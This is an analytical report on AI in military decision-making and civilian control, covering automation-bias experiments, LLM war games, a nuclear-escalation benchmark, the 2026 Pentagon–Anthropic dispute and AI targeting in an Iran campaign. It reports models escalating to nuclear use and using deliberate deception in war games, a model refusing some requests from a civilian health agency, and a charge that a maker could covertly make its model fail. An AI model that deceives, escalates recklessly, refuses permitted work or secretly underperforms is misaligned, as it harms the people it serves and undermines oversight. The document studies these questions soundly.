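*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller 2026) notes that the US Army commissioned four Silicon Valley executives as lieutenant colonels in June 2025. Career officers usually need more than fifteen years to reach that rank. Huntington would not have counted the executives as military professionals, so the army has moved away from his definition to keep control of the technology.

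### Advice that nobody dares to overrule

Brooks thought that civilians might distrust advice based on AI, while Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, worried that they would find it too hard to reject. He argued that civilians can overrule military advice partly because it has always been a matter of opinion. Programs that search war games, simulations and past campaigns for patterns could move that advice closer to verifiable fact. With such analysis in 2003, General Shinseki might have been slightly wrong about the number of troops needed in Iraq, but Wolfowitz could not have dismissed him so easily. Similar support for General McChrystal's 2009 assessment of Afghanistan would have put even more pressure on President Obama.

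A president would keep the legal right to refuse. But the public trusts officers more than politicians, and if the war went badly, everyone would know the president had rejected the numbers. Echevarria feared that presidents would stop refusing, which would give the military control in practice. He also asked whether officers should have some veto power, since civilians had been badly wrong about Iraq.

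He admitted that he was speculating, and one of his examples shows a weakness in the argument. West Point's football team consults its data before deciding whether to gamble on fourth down, its last chance to keep the ball. The gamble succeeded 85.7 percent of the time in 2018 and 66.7 percent in 2019. If results vary that much in a game with fixed rules and many similar decisions to learn from, they will vary more in war. The United States has occupied few countries, in very different conditions, so a program's estimate for Iraq could have looked precise without being reliable. Echevarria notes that some researchers still dispute Shinseki's figure.

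Civilians could also buy their own analysis. Echevarria expected an arms race in which each side would hire the company with the best prediction record, and that company would join the president and the general in their discussions. The military might also punish some commanders for ignoring the official analysis and others for following it when they should have known better.

Technology could also tempt political leaders to bypass military officers. Simonetti and Tripodi point out in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (2020) that live pictures and instant communications let a leader in the capital direct small units on the battlefield. Such a leader may stop consulting his staff and start preventive wars "not because they must but because they can". The temptation is older than AI, since President Johnson picked bombing targets in Vietnam, but AI makes it easier for leaders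 to believe that their staff has nothing to add.

### Prediction and judgement

Echevarria took the phrase "prediction machines" from a book that the economist Avi Goldfarb co-wrote. Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay later applied the idea to war. They argue that a decision requires data, a prediction, a judgement about which outcomes matter and how much, and then an action. AI makes predictions easier to make, which makes good data and sound judgement more valuable. For example, a program might estimate an 80 percent chance that an enemy commander is in a building, but someone still has to weigh that chance against the risk to a family living upstairs.

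Goldfarb and Lindsay concluded that automation suits tasks with good data and clear aims. If the data are good but the aims are hard to state, people should work alongside the machine. If the aims are clear but the data are poor, commanders may automate too early.

This gives civilians a firmer place than Echevarria did, because even with a better estimate of the troops needed in Iraq, Bush would still have had to judge whether the war was worth sending them. But *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that the line between the machine's prediction and the person's judgement will blur as armies use software at every level. It also argues that predictions will be worse where data are scarce, as they are for nuclear war. Programmers make judgements too, as Lavender's reportedly did when they chose its training data.

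In 2023 Lindsay added that institutions determine whether prediction and judgement fit together. AI does well in commerce because companies work within shared rules that keep their data and aims fairly stable, whereas in war the enemy tries to destroy that stability. Military AI should therefore work best on more orderly tasks, such as supply and administration. For other tasks, it will depend on organisations that can keep the data consistent and state their aims clearly.

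General Dempsey explained that presidents often can't state clearly what they want until they have seen the options. But a planning program needs an objective. If the president has not given one, a staff officer has to enter one, and the resulting options will reflect that officer's guess about the purpose of the war.

### Software that selects what commanders see

According to Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that AI systems in the Pentagon's networks increasingly determine which data count as "viable and valuable", which patterns come first and which options reach the commander. The commander then works from the software's ranking instead of the unfiltered reports. An enemy who corrupts the data can influence the decision without firing a shot. Annett and Giordano want doctrine to set out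 how much authority such systems have and to keep commanders accountable for the results.

Staffs have always filtered information, as Strategic Air Command did with Henry Kissinger. But the officers knew what they had left out, and a more persistent visitor could have pressed them. When a program ranks a report so low that nobody opens it, there may be no one who knows that anything is missing. The president is in a worse position than the commander, because officers pick his options from a list the software has already shortened.

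Feaver's condition for shirking shows how opaque software could weaken civilian control. In the earlier example, an officer would gain 2 units by delaying an order and expected a punishment of 2.5, so he obeyed. If opaque software cuts the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.3, the expected punishment falls to 1.5 and he delays. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The officer might, for example, run a planning program on pessimistic assumptions and show the White House only the casualty estimate.

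### Records that civilians can check

Software can also make officers easier to check. Shinseki based his estimate on experience, so senators could not rerun it with a different assumption about the Iraqi police. A program can store the data it used, its settings and every answer it gave. With these records, civilian analysts could change one assumption at a time, as Wohlstetter's team did with the number of Soviet bombs. An inspector could also see that an officer had run the program twelve times and reported the worst result, which would raise the chance of detection.

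Civilians would need access to the records, which the military might refuse in order to keep them secret, as it did with its nuclear war games in 1961. They would also need people to interpret the records, either on their own staffs or from a company.

Repeating the analysis is harder with large language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured this in eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied some of the wording and the country that the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers in total.

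In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose among five options that ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the prompts. Gemini was the most consistent, at 72 percent, and DeepSeek the least, at 25 percent. On 24 percent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An officer with such a tool could keep asking until he got the recommendation he wanted.

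Some of this variation came from the study's design, because the researchers used a setting that lets models vary their answers and shuffled the order of the options on each run. A defence ministry could choose a setting that allows less variation. It could also require officers to report the whole spread of answers, which would give a president more information than any single answer.

### Whether soldiers defer to the machine

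Military crews have trusted machines both too much and too little. In 2003, two accidents with American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people, partly because the system misidentified aircraft and crews usually left it on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites that case as the opposite error, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output. Psychologists call this error algorithm aversion.

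Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or enemy, and could change their answer after hearing from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the best informed. If politicians behave like the public, a single briefing on AI might make a minister more likely to trust it too much.

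In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Each person learned to recognise aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, and the advice was sometimes wrong.

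| Response to the AI's advice, in rounds where people could check it | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

The cadets were also almost twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested. This is sensible and suggests that military education may help. But the cadets had shown more skill when practising the task, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for skill and knowledge of AI. Training had no visible effect on the more common error of refusing good advice, although some people may have refused it because they trusted their own eyes, not because they distrusted the machine.

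*Black Box Warfare*, an Israeli study described in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), came closer to real targeting by rebuilding the interface of a working targeting system and running two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened many civilians. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate them more thoughtfully.

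This is hard to reconcile with the accounts of officers who told +972 Magazine that they had hardly checked Lavender's targets. One reason for the difference may be that the participants had no superior shouting at them for more targets. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide, and think that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted. Experiments on individuals cannot detect whether commanders set that level badly. A careful soldier who follows a lax procedure will still approve bad targets, and whoever wrote the procedure is responsible.

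Senior officers also seem more cautious about AI than the fear of blind deference suggests. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that American service members doubted the value of teaming people with machines in a war against a country of similar strength. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) showed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges descriptions of AI systems for strategic decisions in October 2023, varying the systems' features at random. The officers trusted a system more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, kept some human control or was regulated, especially internationally. Those who favoured approval by Congress also trusted AI more than others did. The systems were hypothetical, but the results give civilians a reason to think that oversight would help officers adopt AI, not just slow them down.

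### Experts and models in war games

Civilians also need to know whether a model's advice resembles an experienced person's. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan, first on the rules for using a new AI weapon and then on what to do after the weapon had killed Chinese sailors by mistake. Three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same game.

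GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models matched the experts less closely. GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three to fire on Chinese vessels. Unlike the human teams, the simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told them to. Describing every member of a team as a pacifist, or as an "aggressive sociopath", made no significant difference. A president who wants the unequal dialogue that Cohen described needs advisers who argue, and the simulated ones rarely did.

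In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategist Kenneth Payne had newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models' reasoning was far more sophisticated than the stilted discussions of 2024, and it included deliberate deception.

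The models were also quick to escalate. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender in 329 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, mostly through restraint, so an official who had tested it only that way would have thought it too cautious. In its eight games with a deadline, it won six and used nuclear weapons in all eight.

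Jensen and colleagues got a much milder result than Payne from models of about the same generation. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers on escalation, and threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent. The models threatened or used nuclear weapons 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in policy. The format probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, since Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent over many turns, while Jensen's answered one question at a time.

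Neither study had human players, so neither shows whether people would have done better. Companies also replace their models every few months, and a result holds only for the version tested. But together the two studies give civilians good reason to ask how a model was tested as well as what the test found.

### The army's staff trials

Officers using a model as part of a team may catch its mistakes. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes how the Army War College tried this in a July 2025 war game for officers training for senior staffs. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the start because of problems in earlier trials. The team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

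The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources. The players noticed this about thirty minutes into the game, but one of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly made them lose the game. Wilcox and Metcalf blame anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The officers made a mistake that the West Point cadets had mostly avoided. They were working from a finished plan rather than identifying a single aircraft, so the error was harder to see and took more work to correct.

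In another exercise that month, army strategists planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack. They chose a much less aggressive policy than Donovan had first recommended. They also forgot to consider Taiwan, and the software's output did not mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about the unfamiliar, but this is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, the strategists missed it too, and GPT-4o was a 2024 model. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

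Other trials went better. In November 2025 the army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth ran a war game in which AI raised the planners' output and helped novices apply doctrine in more depth, according to an article in Small Wars Journal (2026). The air force has used AI to cut the time needed to judge the outcome of a war-game move from hours to minutes. These reports come from institutions that were promoting the technology, just as many of the warnings come from institutions that teach traditional command. Both sets of results fit the view that AI helps with procedure more reliably than with choosing a plan.

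### When nobody understands the system

A general may know how to use a model without knowing why it recommends a strike. The senator questioning him will not know either, and the engineers who trained the model often cannot explain a particular answer. All three can still contribute something. The general knows how a tired staff will handle a bad plan, the engineers know what data went into the model, and the senator has to answer to voters for the result.

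Understanding how a system works matters less when testers can count its mistakes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so testers can measure how often a program misidentifies one, and both officers and civilians can use the figure. On such tasks the testers' expertise counts most, and their independence matters as much as their skill. Scale AI, which supplied the army with Donovan, also co-wrote the nuclear benchmark with CSIS. Their findings were unflattering to the models, and they published their data, so there is no sign of bias. But a government that relied on its suppliers for all such tests would have no independent way to learn when the suppliers were wrong.

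A tester can certify that a model recognizes aircraft, but nobody can certify its advice on whether to threaten a nuclear attack in the same way. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to mark the models against, and they did not collect human answers for comparison because even experts disagree sharply. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders deciding on war will nevertheless take a fluent answer for the product of careful moral thought and feel less responsible for what follows.

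Wilcox and Metcalf offer the most practical safeguard: the person who briefs a plan must understand it and take responsibility for its consequences. Staff officers who no longer understand a plan should stop and work without the machine until they do. That rule would also protect civilian control. A president cannot question a model about its training, but he can ask a general why he believes in a plan, whatever software helped produce it. If the general can answer only that the system recommended it, he is asking the president to defer to a company's product rather than to military experience.

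## The 2026 dispute over whether a company may limit military use of AI

Armed forces that use a company's model also depend on the company's terms of sale. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, disputed two of those terms, and two federal courts reached opposite results.

### From the January memorandum to the blacklisting

American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for these agencies. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence or mount offensive cyber operations, but not for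 lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy. His AI strategy memorandum ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

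Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

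Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

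Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He signed the formal finding on 3 March, and that week the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

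### The department's evidence

Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained about the company's statements to the press and about an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports that identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the blacklisting, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

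Michael's most serious charge was that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would involve the company's staff in the decision even when a commander had only minutes to act, which is what the department said it feared.

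Other evidence weakens the claim that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's finding, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

### Two laws and two courts

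Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Both laws let the department exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently.

| | Procurement law of 2010 (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
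| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge set the designation aside, 27 August 2026 | Judges upheld it 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary ruling for Anthropic in March and ruled for it again in August. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had no basis for treating it as an adversary. The government did not answer evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and cited a lack of trust instead. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters'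 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

The judges in Washington had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

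Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted. Katsas considered this manipulating a product to deny its function, however noble the reason. On the point about installed models, he replied that the department needs new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one. This is compatible with Lin's finding, because Anthropic cannot alter a model the Pentagon already has, but a military that keeps an old model for fear of the next one will fall behind.

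One of those refusals both supports and weakens the Pentagon's case. In 2025 Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version Anthropic made for national security work, and the company then helped fix the problem.

Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim, and Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his reasoning at length. He reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department kept buying from it and negotiating with it, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. This argument from timing is strong, but Lin had the same dates and gave more weight to what Trump and Hegseth wrote on 27 February.

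Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and malicious code, so she concluded that it covers only hostile acts carried out by deception. In her view, a supplier that openly states and enforces its limits is neither hostile nor deceptive. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

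The majority has a point about the wording, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary", but Henderson is more persuasive about the consequences. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, notes that the majority took "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Almost any software licence declines to allow some uses. The law's main remaining safeguard is that the secretary must find that milder measures are not reasonably available, and the majority let him make "a clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude.

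Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's statements about the law point to different threats. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it would, because it had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. Until the court decides, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's other business.

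### Who should set the limit

The department appeals to democracy, arguing that voters chose the president, who appoints the secretary, and that nobody elected Amodei. Thayer (2026) makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier the military depends on cannot also keep control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders then do not know what they can count on. If every supplier wrote its own limits, an officer planning an operation would have to check several companies' rules, and a company could change its limits at the next contract renewal.

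But the department itself sets many of the limits on what is "lawful." For example, its own directive, not an act of Congress, requires the senior review of autonomous weapons, and a deputy secretary can waive that review. "Any lawful use" therefore allows whatever the department's civilian leaders have not chosen to forbid, at least until Congress acts.

Anthropic claimed the right of any seller to decline a sale, and also argued from its expertise. The argument from expertise is persuasive on autonomous weapons. Engineers who have watched a model fail know things about it that a general does not, and buyers should want a maker to warn them when its product is unfit for a purpose. But the argument applies only to one model at one time, so a limit based on unreliability should lapse when testing shows that a new version is reliable enough.

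The limit on surveillance is different because how far the state may watch its citizens is a question of rights, on which neither software engineers nor military officers have special authority. Amodei's reason for the limit, that the law has not caught up, is an argument for changing the law. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A company is entitled to refuse on those grounds, just as the government is entitled to buy elsewhere.

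This leads to a third position, that Congress should write the rule. A contract binds only one supplier, so when the Pentagon replaces Claude, the two limits end unless the next company insists on them. A statute would bind every supplier and every later secretary, and legislators would have to defend it to voters. Congress did this for the atomic bomb in 1946, when it took custody away from the army without leaving the matter to the scientists who had built the weapon. The bills now before Congress would address part of the issue.

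Legislation has drawbacks too. Congress moves slowly, its committees are short of technical staff, and a definition written for the models of 2026 may fit those of 2028 poorly. These objections are weaker for surveillance, where the principle does not depend on how well the software works. For autonomous weapons, they are a reason for Congress to specify who decides and what testing must come first, and to leave the performance figures to regulations that officials can revise.

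### Retired officers as witnesses

A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers asked on 12 March to file a brief supporting Anthropic, the day after the company sought an emergency halt to the designation, and the judges admitted it in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, joined a separate brief for Anthropic, and a group of former senior national security officials filed another. Thayer's was the only outside brief for the department in the D.C. Circuit.

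Their support made it harder for the department to present the dispute simply as a company against the military, since some people who had run the services and commanded troops did not think Hegseth was defending the armed forces. But the weight their rank deserved depended on the issue. A retired admiral has no special insight into what Congress meant by "manipulate" or into whether Hegseth acted out of spite, which Lin judged from emails, dates and social media posts.

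Experience mattered more on two practical questions. The first was whether a supplier's restrictions could make an operation fail, which Katsas called a "deeply sobering prospect". Someone who has planned operations can say whether a staff would put a language model where its refusal would be fatal, and what the staff would do if the model stopped working. The second was whether milder measures were available, such as keeping Claude for intelligence analysis and using another model near weapons. Former service secretaries, who were civilian appointees, have managed equipment programmes and know how hard it is to change suppliers. On this point, the group's authority therefore came from its civilian members as much as from its generals.

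Neither question decided the case. The law gives the judgement about risk to the secretary, and the majority deferred to him because he holds the office. Henderson, the only judge on the panel who agreed with the retired officers, based her dissent on the wording and history of the law, so the strength of her argument did not depend on their signatures. Courts should probably treat rank this way. The signatures may have mattered more outside the courtroom, though the surveys of 2018 to 2021 suggest that people would have judged the signatories partly by whether they already agreed with them.

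### The competence-control trade-off

The Pentagon wanted a model that Hegseth called "exquisite" and also wanted its maker to have no say over its use. No government can maximize both its use of outsiders' skill and its control over them, a tension that Johansen and Kruck call the competence-control trade-off.

They sort the ways of control by two distinctions. A government can build capacity, by paying for skills and institutions, or it can set rules for companies that have the skills already. It can also act by command, with sanctions, or by cooperation and incentives. That gives four modes:

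- Collaborative capacity-building pools public and private skills, and relies on companies wanting the partnership to continue.
- Soft regulation leaves companies to follow voluntary guidelines that the state does not enforce.
- Centralised capacity-building develops skills inside the government, so that it can do without the companies.
- Hard regulation sets precise, binding duties in laws or contracts and punishes companies that break them.

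Officials face pressure from technical change and from rivalry with other powers. These two pressures combine in four ways, and American policy on autonomous weapons has gone through all four.

| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate technical change | Collaborative capacity-building (1990s) | Centralised capacity-building (mid to late 2010s) |
| Strong technical change | Soft regulation (2000s to mid-2010s) | Hard regulation (early 2020s) |

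Their measures are rough. They measure rivalry by how officials described China and by military spending, on which the United States outspent China about thirteen times over in the 1990s and 3.7 times in 2015. They measure technical change by patents, computing power and reports of breakthroughs. They call change in the later 2010s moderate because patenting levelled off, although AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in those years.

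Their history stops in the early 2020s, so the Anthropic dispute is a fair test of the theory on events it was not built to explain. Both pressures were strong in 2026, and the theory predicts hard regulation when they are. Hegseth's memorandum put a binding term in every AI contract, and the department punished Anthropic for refusing it. The predicted loss of competence also followed, since the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using a model it admired while other parts of the government sought access to Anthropic's next one.

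Johansen and Kruck's concept of control fits the purpose of Hegseth's clause less well. They define control as preventing companies from working badly or from developing and using technology in ways the state does not want, whereas the clause stopped a company from limiting what the state could do. It imposed hard regulation on the supplier but loosened the restrictions on the use of the weapon. "State control" in this sense can grow without increasing the public's control over the military.

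The department had also accepted Anthropic's own usage policy until 2025, which looks like soft regulation continuing in a period of hard rules. The theory allows modes of regulation to overlap, so this does not refute it, but allowing overlap makes the theory harder to test.

Competition between companies also affects how much capability a government gives up when it insists on control. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because he had other suppliers. If their models were nearly as good, he lost little capability by insisting on the term he wanted. If only one company could have done the work, the threat to blacklist it would have been much harder to carry out, and the Defense Production Act, which can force a company to supply the government, would have looked more attractive.

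### A dispute with three parties

The main theories of civilian control concern civilians who command and officers who obey, and Anthropic was neither. Hegseth used the language of civilian control when he complained that an unelected company held a veto, but the principle exists because soldiers have the weapons and could refuse to give up power. A company that declines to sell has no such power over the government, but it can have considerable power over an operation if the armed forces have built their systems around its product.

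Huntington's theory does not account for a company like Anthropic. Nobody offered Anthropic the freedom he wanted for politically neutral officers, and it had openly campaigned on AI policy. If part of the officers' expertise is now built into a commercial product, a government can leave the officers alone, as Huntington advised, and the company that makes the product can still influence how they fight.

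Feaver's principal-agent theory extends further, since a supplier, like an officer, knows things its employer cannot check. In the theory, an agent weighs what it would gain by shirking against the chance of detection and the likelihood and severity of punishment. A shirking officer might hide what he was doing, but Anthropic announced its refusal, so detection was certain and it had only the likelihood and severity of punishment to weigh against the gain. It may have underestimated the likelihood, because the department had never acted against it for its limits before. It may also have valued its principles, or its reputation for having them, above billions of dollars in lost business.

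Feaver's claim that civilians have the right to be wrong is also hard to apply to a company. Under that principle, officers should carry out a decision they think foolish because they serve under orders, but a company has taken on only the duties in its contract and can refuse the next contract. The principle still protects the president's decision, so Anthropic could not properly have accepted the Pentagon's terms and then secretly trained Claude to fail at tasks the company disliked. Michael accused Anthropic in his memorandum of being capable of roughly that, and Lin found no evidence that it would do so.

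Serving officers hardly appear in the dispute. The three officials behind the finding were Michael, another under secretary and the department's chief information officer, and the argument was between political appointees and executives. Neither court was asked to consider how often Claude would pick the wrong target under realistic conditions, a question that officers and engineers could have settled together. An officer who shared Amodei's doubts could have raised them with superiors, or with Congress if asked, but could not have published a refusal.

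## AI targeting in the Iran war and its oversight, 2026

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. US forces used Anthropic's Claude to help choose the targets. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing the model was a sign of how much the military depended on it. Congress, its auditors and the defence secretary have all since had to deal with the scale of AI targeting in the campaign, Operation Epic Fury.

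### Targets, strikes and approvals

Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, had access to Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. It used the two together to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). That was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pentagon data show a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, reports that the programme has raised targeting to as many as 5,000 targets in a single day. These accounts do not establish how much of the work Claude did and how much Maven's existing image-recognition software did.

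The figures measure speed, not how many of the targets were correct. Many people can check targets at once, so a rate of 1,000 a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not by itself mean that targets went unchecked. If an analyst spent an hour on each target, 1,000 a day would require about 42 analysts working around the clock, which a large headquarters could supply. At 5,000 a day, it would need more than 200. Staff may also have checked many of the first day's targets before the war began. An overseer would therefore want to know how many people checked the targets and what information they had.

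In law, authority to strike ran from Trump through Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to the head of Central Command, who could let officers below him approve individual targets. The Pentagon has been unwilling to give details, and in April a spokesperson declined to comment on Maven, citing operational security (DefenseScoop, 2026). Secrecy about the software has a purpose, because an enemy who knew what it looks for could hide from it. But Iran would learn very little from the rank of the officers who approved strikes or the number of people who reviewed them. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the administration was missing a chance to educate Americans, who were drawing their own conclusions about lethal autonomous weapons.

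The Pentagon committed itself to Maven before anyone could have studied its results in the war. Three weeks in, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that Steve Feinberg, the civilian deputy defence secretary, was making the system a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. Every combatant command already used Maven, and Feinberg's decision will shape what officers see for years.

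### The school in Minab

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that a missile strike during the campaign hit a school near a military base in the Iranian town of Minab and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026), in The Intercept, attributes the destruction to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which American warships fired at Iran.

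The claims about AI have weaker support. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer found only "speculation" that Claude had a part in the strike. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, argued in The Guardian in late March that Maven and the officials behind it bore much more responsibility than Claude. He wrote that the school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest, and that Maven selected it because of that outdated information. He blamed people who had failed to update a database, and others who had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

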